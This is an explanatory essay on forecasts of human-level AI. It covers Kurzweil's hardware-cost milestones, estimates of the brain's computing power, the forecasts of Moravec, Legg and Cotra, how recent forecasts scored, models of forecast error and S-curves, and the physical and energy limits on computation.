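In 2005 Kurzweil mentioned that some estimates of the brain's computation were 100 times below his, and in *The Singularity is Nearer* he adopts the lower estimate of 10¹⁴ calculations per second. By that estimate, the average AI chip purchase at the end of 2025 was already within about 10% of one brain per $1,000, and the TPU v6e provided more than two brains per $1,000. He gave Science Friday an even lower figure, about a trillion calculations per second. By that figure, Nvidia's P100 chip passed one brain per $1,000 in 2016, when $1,000 bought about 2.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second.

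Kurzweil could describe his first milestone as more or less on time only because he lowered the target. The revision has little effect on the distant milestones, bringing the equivalent of all human brains forward only from 2096 to 2084.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain. One method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's cells and connections. Another takes a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit. Carlsmith finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second plausible. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ are needed below 10%.

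At 49% growth, $1,000 already buys the lowest of these amounts. It buys 10¹⁵ in 2032, 10¹⁷ in 2044 and 10²¹ in 2067. Carlsmith stresses that his numbers are back-of-the-envelope calculations and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He estimates how much computing would be enough with the right software, which is easier to establish than the minimum needed.

The price in the milestone is as arbitrary as the brain estimate. Most employers would pay more than $1,000 for a machine that could replace a worker, so AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) estimated when computing would cost no more than a person. At $100 an hour, a computer that runs for three years could cost $2.6 million. AI Impacts assumed the brain performs 1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the target is 0.4 to 13 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar. With growth rates between 16% and 78%, the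 same constant-rate formula gave dates from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future.

The range has narrowed a lot since then. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 9 × 10¹⁰ 16-bit operations per second, more than 20 times the low end of the target and about 70% of the high end. At 49% growth a year, that figure would pass the high end around the end of 2026. Kurzweil's price of $1,000 is 2,600 times lower, a difference that would take almost 20 years to make up at this rate.

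All these dates are based only on arithmetic speed, but a computer that matches the brain would also need enough memory and fast data transfer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8% a year, and at that rate a tenfold gain takes about 31 years instead of 5.8. If memory bandwidth were the limit and were 100 times too low, the first milestone would move from the 2030s to the late 2080s.

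## Forecasts of human-level AI based on constant growth

Hans Moravec (1998), Shane Legg (2009–2011) and Ajeya Cotra (2020) made three of the best-known forecasts of human-level AI by extending trends with roughly constant growth rates, without assuming double-exponential growth. Their dates range from the 2020s to about 2050. All three also assumed that AI would reach a certain level of ability once it had enough computing power, which is harder to defend than the growth rates.

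### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimates the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, one of the methods that Carlsmith later compared. The retina detects edges and movement, and computer vision programs need about 1,000 MIPS to do the same job. Moravec multiplies this by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina, and gets 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. This is a hundredth of Kurzweil's 2005 estimate.

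Moravec (1998) predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that cheap machines would match the brain's computing power, about 100 million MIPS, in the 2020s. His chart of computing per dollar bends upward, and he called the growth faster than exponential, but a constant growth rate can give the same forecast. AI programs in 1998 typically ran on about 500 MIPS. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes a 200,000-fold increase, or 17.6 doublings, and any constant doubling time between 15 and 21 months completes them in the 2020s.

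Hardware improved roughly as fast as forecast. By the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips came within about 10% of this target, although that figure counts simple 16-bit calculations, which often do less than an instruction on a general-purpose computer.

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of hardware, and considered separately how people might create the software. He made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

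### Legg's distribution

In 2009 Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind a year later, gave a probability distribution for when human-level artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The most likely year was 2025 and the mean was 2028, with a 90% range from 2018 to 2036. The mean is later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. At the end of 2011 he kept the forecast unchanged, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war would intervene.

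In a 2023 podcast interview, Legg traced these dates to two trends he had taken from Kurzweil's writing around 2001: computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He did not use a formula to get from the trends to the dates. He reasoned that as both grew, learning algorithms that could use them would become more valuable, so researchers would look for such algorithms and probably find them. By the 2020s, an AI system could learn from far more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. This argument requires only exponential growth, and unlike Moravec's, it includes a reason why software should improve as hardware does.

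In 2011, Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, a single system that would learn basic vision, hearing, movement and language and solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019, separate systems had learned most of these skills, but none clearly had all of them.

Legg's main forecast has barely changed since. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he sees even odds that an agent will be able to do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform by 2028. He expects full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

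### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020) wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. The report forecasts transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, then estimates when a developer could afford it.

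Cotra bases her estimates of the required computation, called anchors, on biology. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a person performs about 10²⁴ in the first 32 years of life, which is the lowest anchor. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Most of the anchors in between are for training a neural network that does about as much computation per second as the brain. Training takes more computation if the network must act for a long time before its success can be measured, so Cotra includes versions for short, medium and long tasks. Another anchor bases the number of adjustable values in the network on the amount of information in the human genome. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, she divided 90% of the probability among the anchors and left 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

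Three trends then make training more affordable:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of US GDP.

A simplified calculation shows how hardware, algorithms and spending combine. Suppose a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, and better algorithms make each operation in 2025 worth four in 2020. A billion-dollar training run in 2025 is then equivalent to 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 methods. This figure grows 2.46-fold a year (1.32 for hardware × 1.32 for algorithms × 1.41 for spending) until spending reaches its ceiling of about $300 billion in 2041, and about 1.8-fold a year after that.

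The middle column of the table gives the resulting dates, and the last column gives the dates with only the rate of algorithmic progress changed. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

| Operations required with 2020 methods | Affordable if algorithms halve the need every 2.5 years | Affordable if they halve it every 8 months |
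|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 2032 | 2027 |
| 10³³ | 2040 | 2031 |
| 10³⁶ | 2051 | 2035 |

Changing the constant rate, without any acceleration, moves the last date forward by 16 years. Cotra's actual model is less sensitive to this change because it also limits the total improvement in algorithms. The eight-month figure comes from language models between 2012 and 2023 and may not hold for other systems or later years. Her assumption that prices halve every 2.5 years has held up better. It matches Epoch AI's long-run trend for AI chips, though prices have fallen faster since 2023.

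*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% in the original model to 35%, and moved the median from about 2050 to about 2040. Cotra had come to think that AI that could automate AI research would be transformative enough, which is a lower bar, and that training on short tasks might be sufficient. She had also seen deep learning continue to improve with scale.

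Cotra's timelines have since become much shorter. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. In November, after METR's assessment of Anthropic, she wrote that a naive extrapolation would give superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, so this forecast no longer assumes a constant growth rate.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the 2020 report with predicting the AI boom and making better assumptions than most of its critics. But it says that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible, and that serious opinion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

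### Whether hardware supplies software

The dispute over whether more computing power leads to more capable AI is older than any of these forecasts. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow even for simple stereo vision. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy joked that these would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

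Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that even if hardware keeps improving exponentially, faster computers do not produce the software for human-level intelligence. People would first need a detailed scientific understanding of how the brain thinks, and they argued that such understanding doesn't grow exponentially. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need to get further, an effect Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. They pointed out that the AI programs of the time were brittle and worked only within narrow limits. They expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the Singularity was near.

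Kurzweil replied the same month in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He cited a report to the US president about a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000, so algorithms doubled the speed about once a year and processors about every 18 months. Kurzweil also argued that the brain is less complicated than it looks. The genome holds only about 50 million bytes of information after compression, far too little to specify every circuit separately, so he reasoned that much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns.

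The planning example shows that software can improve as fast as hardware on a problem that people already know how to solve. Allen and Greaves instead doubted that researchers would soon find methods for problems they could not yet solve at all.

Researchers did find such methods, but neither side had described them well. Developers built today's AI by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, without the theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary or the detailed reverse-engineering of the brain that Kurzweil expected. Legg came closest when he argued that cheap computing and plentiful data would lead researchers to algorithms that exploit them. Such learning algorithms turn extra computing power into new abilities without anyone having to write the software for each one, so the objection was weaker than it seemed in 2011.

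Even if software does follow hardware, the brain may be a poor guide to how much computation human-level AI needs. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose dispute with Cotra prompted Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, notes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will need 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, and they may use computation differently too. The true requirement could therefore lie far from all of Cotra's estimates, in either direction.

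### Abilities that arrived before the cheap hardware

If recent growth rates continue, computing power equivalent to a human brain, as Kurzweil estimated it in 2005, will not fall to $1,000 until around 2038. AI has already gained many abilities before that date. In September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, with a computer-checked proof. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published 722 AI-generated papers that addressed more than 370 open problems.

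One reason is that developers were never limited to spending $1,000. At late-2025 prices, a billion dollars buys chips that provide about 9,000 brain-equivalents. If price-performance grows at 49% a year, a developer who spends a million times as much can get a given amount of computing power about 35 years earlier. The developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, so the price of the whole cluster is a poor guide to what one user pays.

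Algorithms are the other reason. Cotra's post *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) guesses that a leading model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token (a word or part of a word). At 100 tokens per second, that is 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, 1/25 of her estimate for the brain and 1/250 of Kurzweil's. In theory, $1,000 of late-2025 chips could run two copies at that speed, but memory limits would reduce this.

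Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, but training one has been the larger hurdle for AI. The date when $1,000 buys as much computing power as a brain therefore does not reliably predict when an ability will first appear. It may better predict when an ability will become cheap enough to use everywhere, though that also depends on how efficient the algorithms are by then.

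Moravec's date still looks good, because the hardware he forecast and many human-level abilities both arrived in the mid-2020s, but this is weak evidence for his method. With Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power, the same method would have predicted those abilities about 12 years too late. With the much lower estimate of a trillion calculations per second, it would have predicted them about a decade too early. The match also depends on spending per system, which Moravec's forecast left out.

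A single threshold also can't describe abilities that arrive at very different times. In January 2026, Cotra listed ten tasks and estimated which of them AI would manage by the end of the year. By August, AI was well ahead of her forecast in mathematics, with perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and somewhat ahead in playing and designing games. Its progress in planning events and making videos roughly matched her forecast. No AI had organized a wedding for 100 guests, and she thought this was because AI still lacked the necessary reliability and judgment.

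Moravec had expected this kind of unevenness. His 1998 paper compares growing computer power to a flood rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and social interaction among the highest peaks. This order fits the results of 2026 fairly well, but the comparison doesn't indicate when computers will reach the peaks.

### Kurzweil's prediction for 2029

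In 1999, Kurzweil first predicted human-level AI for 2029. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000, with the winnings going to charity, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026) links the 1999 forecast to machines capable of a trillion operations per second. But Kurzweil's 2001 essay estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, 20,000 times as many.

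Kurzweil's date of 2029 does not require double-exponential growth either. If the growth rate in his formula stayed at its 2000 level, $1,000 would first buy computing power equivalent to a human brain in 2026 instead of 2023, still three years before 2029. Kurzweil expected cheap hardware first and the software some years later. Many abilities came before the cheap hardware, so if he turns out to be right about 2029, it will be partly for reasons he did not give.

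In September 2026, Ray Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and, by 2045, a merger of human and machine intelligence that could multiply our intelligence a millionfold, according to ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he says that putting language and purpose into a machine has "already been done", and he expects this extension of human thinking to grow "exponentially".

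### How recent forecasts have scored

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months usually took six to 18.

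Todd had joined a forecasting panel in August 2025, so some of the forecasts are his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
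| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

On both tests, Todd's forecasts were higher than those of most other people. The largest errors were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty in about 2054. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. But most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

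Todd gives two reasons for his errors, both about how to extend a trend. In early 2025, he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old rate and the new one. A time horizon of one hour in February 2025 grows to about nine hours by December 2026 if it doubles every seven months, the old rate, and to about 45 hours if it doubles every four months, the new one.

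Todd had also thought in percentage points, as if going from 10% to 12% on a test were as much progress as going from 2% to 4%. With steady exponential progress, a score far from 100% would go from 10% to 20% in the time it takes to go from 2% to 4%. Thinking in percentage points is an example of the "intuitive linear" habit that Kurzweil warned about. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

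For this period, the scoring therefore supports constant-rate forecasts over linear ones, and recent rates over older ones. It can't show that the recent rate will last, or that growth is only exponential. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration. The misses are also not independent, because reasoning models raised scores on many tests at once. Most of the forecasts were people's judgments, so their failure doesn't measure how well a formula would have done. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* offers some evidence on this from an earlier tournament, in which individual superforecasters and experts easily beat the public on questions about the near future but did no better than simple algorithms.

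Forecasts that assumed acceleration were not clearly more accurate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's estimates that by November 2026 AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. All of them now expect an AI system in 2027 that a company would rather keep than its entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows development.

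Forecasters disagree about the timing in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of both forecasts, expects superintelligence in 2027, while the economist Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Erdil puts the chance that AI surpasses every human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

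## Forecast error, saturation and physical limits

A constant growth rate may be a reasonable assumption for ten or twenty years, but a forecast for 2100 extends it for about 75. Normal year-to-year variation alone makes the computing power that $1,000 will buy in 2100 uncertain by about eight orders of magnitude. Energy is a more serious problem, because chips of the present kind will probably reach their maximum efficiency around 2040. Matching the combined computing power of all human brains for $1,000 would then require computers that hardly ever erase information, or almost free electricity.

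### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well constant growth rates predict the cost of a technology. They model the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. In a random walk, each shock shifts all later costs, so forecast errors accumulate. If one instead fits a straight line to the logarithm of the cost, a shock is only a temporary departure from the line.

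Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and Japanese beer. They dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them nuclear electricity and crude oil. For the other 53, they forecast costs up to 20 years ahead from every possible date in the record, estimating the drift from the previous five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

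If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, in units of K², is

[(m − 1)/(m − 3)] · (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The τ in the second bracket comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from errors in the estimated drift, which matter more the further ahead one forecasts. The fraction in front allows for uncertainty about K and is close to 1 for long records.

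The errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice its prediction. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less than they would if they were independent. Allowing for this correlation multiplies the predicted squared error of a long-range forecast by about 1.9, which matches the data well.

These tests provide little evidence about a 75-year forecast. Only one of the 53 series, for US milk, is long enough to test a forecast more than 34 years ahead. Beyond 11 years, progress appears to have been slower than predicted. Leaving out the 13 technologies also makes the method look more accurate than it would have been in practice, because nobody could have known in advance which technologies would keep improving. Farmer and Lafond suggest that, for computing, a constant rate may be a good approximation only over about 50 years or less.

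Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production instead of time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that its errors are usually in the same direction as those of time-based forecasts and similar in size.

### A range for 2100

Farmer and Lafond's transistor data contain 37 yearly changes and give a K of 0.24. There are 74 years from the end of 2025 to the start of 2100, so τ + τ²/m is 74 + 148 = 222. The standard error is 0.24 × √(1.9 × 222), or about 4.9 in natural logarithms (2.1 orders of magnitude). Two-thirds of the squared error comes from uncertainty about the drift.

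The table applies this to the forecast of constant 49% annual growth. At that rate, $1,000 would buy computing power equivalent to all human brains in 2096 and 5.9 × 10²⁶ cps in 2100. The second row assumes nine years of data, because the evidence for 49% goes back only to 2016. The third row uses the more volatile cost of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory.

| Volatility (K) | Years of data | 95% range for 2100 (cps per $1,000) | 90% range for all human brains for $1,000 |
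|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (transistors) | 37 | 4 × 10²² to 9 × 10³⁰ | 2080–2120 |
| 0.24 (transistors) | 9 | 4 × 10¹⁹ to 9 × 10³³ | 2073–2154 |
| 0.38 (DRAM) | 37 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ to 2 × 10³³ | 2073–2143 |

Kurzweil's formula gives 2.3 × 10⁵⁸ for 2100, more than eight standard errors above the central forecast even in the second row. Random variation around a constant trend could not plausibly produce a gap that large, so the trend would have to change. The ranges also depend on no physical or economic limit slowing growth.

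### Why an early S-curve looks exponential

Growth that looks exponential may be the early part of an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that this is true of all natural growth. His model is the logistic curve

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and t₀ is the date at which growth is halfway to the ceiling. The relative growth rate is α(1 − X/M). It is almost constant while X is small, then falls towards zero.

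When an S-curve reaches 10% of its ceiling, the exponential that matches its early growth is only 11% higher. The exponential is twice as high as the S-curve at 50% of the ceiling and ten times as high at 90%. Computers from the same date can differ tenfold in price-performance, so a ceiling could be hard to detect until price-performance had nearly reached it.

Modis tries to estimate the ceiling indirectly. He argues that a process cannot seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its final size. Before then, he compares it to a seedling, which may not survive. In his three examples (US oil production, transistors per chip and world population), growth became important at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. If computing has now reached that stage, it can grow at most another 14-fold, which is far too little for a Singularity.

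The history of chips contradicts this rule. Computers were already changing society in 2000, when Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion, about 1,900 times as many. Modis expected transistor counts to grow less than eightfold after 2012, when the newest Intel processor in his data had about 3 billion. That implies a limit of about 24 billion. The H100 has over three times as many, although it is a different and larger kind of chip.

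Modis also compared an S-curve with an exponential on a much longer timescale. He collected dates for 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet, and estimated how much change each one brought. The exponential predicted further milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and infinite change by about 2023. The S-curve predicted the next milestone in 2033.

The fact that change has not become infinite is not evidence against exponential growth over time. Modis's curve was exponential in the number of milestones, but each interval between milestones was about half as long as the one before, so the curve is hyperbolic in calendar time and, unlike an exponential, becomes infinite at a finite date. Modis also acknowledges that some of his data were weak and that one of his lists consisted of his own guesses.

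### Whether new technologies keep taking over

In his reply, printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil repeats his argument that price-performance keeps improving after the S-curve of any single technology levels off. He dismisses several of Modis's examples, such as car accidents and AIDS cases, because they are not information technologies. As evidence that the next technology had begun to take over, he cites memory chips and image sensors with circuits stacked in three dimensions.

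Modis answers that a series of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve, in which each technology replaces the last but the series levels off. Kurzweil considers this irrelevant, since computing had already passed through several technologies without slowing down.

Shorter product cycles can't settle the disagreement. Kurzweil treats shrinking intervals between innovations as evidence of acceleration, but in Modis's model, cycles lengthen until the middle of the larger S-curve and then shorten as growth approaches the ceiling. A cycle 41% as long as the longest can therefore occur at either 20% or 80% of the ceiling. Modis noted that Windows Vista and Windows 7 each lasted a little over half as long as Windows XP, and concluded that Windows had used up 69% to 80% of its potential.

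Growth rates across several changes of technology would be better evidence. If Kurzweil is right, each new technology should at least restore the growth rate that the previous one had before it slowed. If a larger S-curve is levelling off, each new technology should bring slower growth than the last.

The record since 2000 fits neither prediction well. GPUs and specialized AI circuits have kept price-performance growing, though more slowly than in the 1990s, and there is no clear sign of a ceiling. A harder test of this growth will come when chipmakers can no longer gain speed by using less precise numbers.

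In a comment on Modis's chapter, Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularized the idea of the Singularity, said the critical question is how much computing and software superhuman intelligence requires. A ceiling would prevent a Singularity only if it were below that level.

The cost of factories could limit growth before physics does. Nagy and colleagues cite Jurvetson's observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. If a factory costs $20 billion today, then at that rate one built in the early 2060s would cost about as much as the world economy now produces in a year. Growth would have to slow before then unless chipmakers adopted a cheaper way of making chips.

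### Lloyd's limit on speed

Physics also sets limits that no change of technology can remove. Kurzweil's own formula implies that computing will approach the limits of matter and energy this century, although he wrote in 2001 that it would not.

Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, derives a maximum speed from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most

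2E / πħ

operations per second. Dividing the work among many parallel processors doesn't raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

One kilogram of matter contains mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. To reach this limit, a computer would have to use all the energy in its mass for calculation. In an ordinary computer, nearly all of that energy stays in the mass of its particles, and each bit uses billions of electrons. Lloyd does not assume that anyone will ever reach the limit.

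If $1,000 buys one kilogram of computer, Kurzweil's formula exceeds the physical limit on computation around 2090. If it buys a tonne, the formula exceeds the limit only about four years later. To match the formula in 2100, $1,000 would have to buy about 42,000 tonnes of computers working at the physical limit.

At a constant 49% a year, price-performance would reach Lloyd's limit in 2238. Across Epoch AI's confidence interval for the growth rate, the date ranges from 2193 at 66% a year to 2301 at 36%. The limit therefore rules out what Kurzweil's formula predicts for the end of the century, but it does not prevent constant growth before 2100.

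In his 2012 reply to Modis, Kurzweil wrote that physics allowed "trillions fold improvement yet to go". Starting from 2012, a trillion-fold improvement would take until about 2046 under his formula and until about 2081 at a constant 49% a year. If only a few trillion-fold improvement remained, his formula would stop holding soon after his date for the Singularity.

### The energy cost of erasing information

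Energy becomes a problem much sooner. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases heat of at least

k_B · T · ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature (300 kelvin) this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lloyd explains that the laws of physics do not destroy information, so the contents of an erased bit must go somewhere. If they end up in the random motion of molecules, the result is heat.

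Real chips use far more energy. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far the present technology, known as CMOS, could improve. They considered 4-bit calculations, which need less energy than more precise ones, and added up the two main costs:

- **Switching transistors.** A reliable switch needs roughly 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum. An efficient 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which perhaps 30 switch in each calculation. With control circuits and other overheads, the number could be as high as 3,000.
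- **Charging wires.** This cost depends on the length of the wires, their number, their electrical capacitance and the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed in 15 years.

Combining the plausible ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit calculations per joule. For 16-bit calculations this is about 2.9 × 10¹⁴, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

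A 207-fold gain takes 7.7 doublings. Counting from the H100's release in 2022, efficiency would reach the estimated limit around 2037 if it doubled every two years, and around 2043 if it doubled every 2.7 years.

So far electricity has been a minor expense. Ho and colleagues calculate that the electricity to run a $30,000 H100 for five years costs about $3,000, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. But if chips keep getting cheaper while their efficiency stops improving, electricity will become the main cost.

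At the same electricity price, $1,000 pays for 228 watts of continuous power over five years. With that power, a chip at the estimated efficiency limit could perform about 6.6 × 10¹⁶ 16-bit calculations per second. At 49% growth, $1,000 of hardware would reach this speed around 2042. After that, the electricity would cost more than the chips, and the total cost of computing could not stay on its old trend even if the hardware were free.

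### Powering the milestones

The table shows how much power a $1,000 computer would need at each milestone. The middle column uses Landauer's minimum at room temperature and only one erased bit per calculation, which is very generous. The last column uses Ho and colleagues' central estimate for 16-bit calculations.

| Milestone | Landauer's minimum | Estimated CMOS limit |
|---|---|---|
| One brain for $1,000 (10¹⁶ cps) | 0.03 milliwatts | 34 watts |
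| One brain for one cent (10²¹ cps per $1,000) | 3 watts | 3.4 megawatts |
| All human brains for $1,000 (10²⁶ cps) | 290 kilowatts | 340 gigawatts |
| All human brains for one cent (10³¹ cps per $1,000) | 29 gigawatts | 34 million gigawatts |

The first milestone is well within the limits of present technology. The computer would use 34 watts, not much more than the brain's 20.

The third milestone is out of reach for CMOS. Even at Landauer's minimum, 10²⁶ irreversible bit operations per second would use $29 of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, so after about 35 hours the electricity would cost more than the $1,000 computer. For five years of electricity to cost only $1,000, the price would have to fall to about 0.008 cents per kilowatt-hour. The one-cent version of the same computer would use a cent's worth of electricity every 1.3 seconds.

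Cooling the computer would not solve this. Landauer's minimum falls as the computer gets colder, but a refrigerator needs energy to move the heat out to a warm room. Even with a perfect refrigerator, the total energy use would be the same as at room temperature.

At Landauer's minimum, an irreversible $1,000 computer that matched Kurzweil's formula for 2100 would need as much power as about 170 billion Suns produce.

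### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate, for example, takes two bits and returns one. If the result is 0, any of three inputs could have produced it. A NOT gate flips a bit, so its input can always be recovered, and in principle it need not release any heat.

A computer can also perform AND without losing information. The Toffoli gate takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original bits. Lloyd notes that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible operations like this are enough for any computation.

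Reversible computing would remove the energy limit in theory, but an actual machine would still erase some information. Intermediate results fill its memory, so it has to undo earlier steps to clear them, which takes time. Correcting an error also means discarding information about what went wrong.

A computer that matched all human brains on 228 watts could erase at most one bit per about 1,260 operations, even if each erasure used only Landauer's minimum energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that reliable switching uses 10 to 100 times that minimum. If each erasure used that much, the limit would be one bit per 13,000 to 130,000 operations.

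The circuits would also have to recover the energy they use for switching. Today's chips discharge their transistors quickly and lose most of the stored energy as heat. Adiabatic circuits avoid much of this loss by switching more gradually. Ho and colleagues leave adiabatic circuits out of their estimate because they are very hard to build with CMOS and would need a substantial redesign to keep signals synchronized. Slower switching also means that a reversible computer would need more circuits to reach the same speed, and the third milestone would require all of that hardware to cost no more than $1,000.
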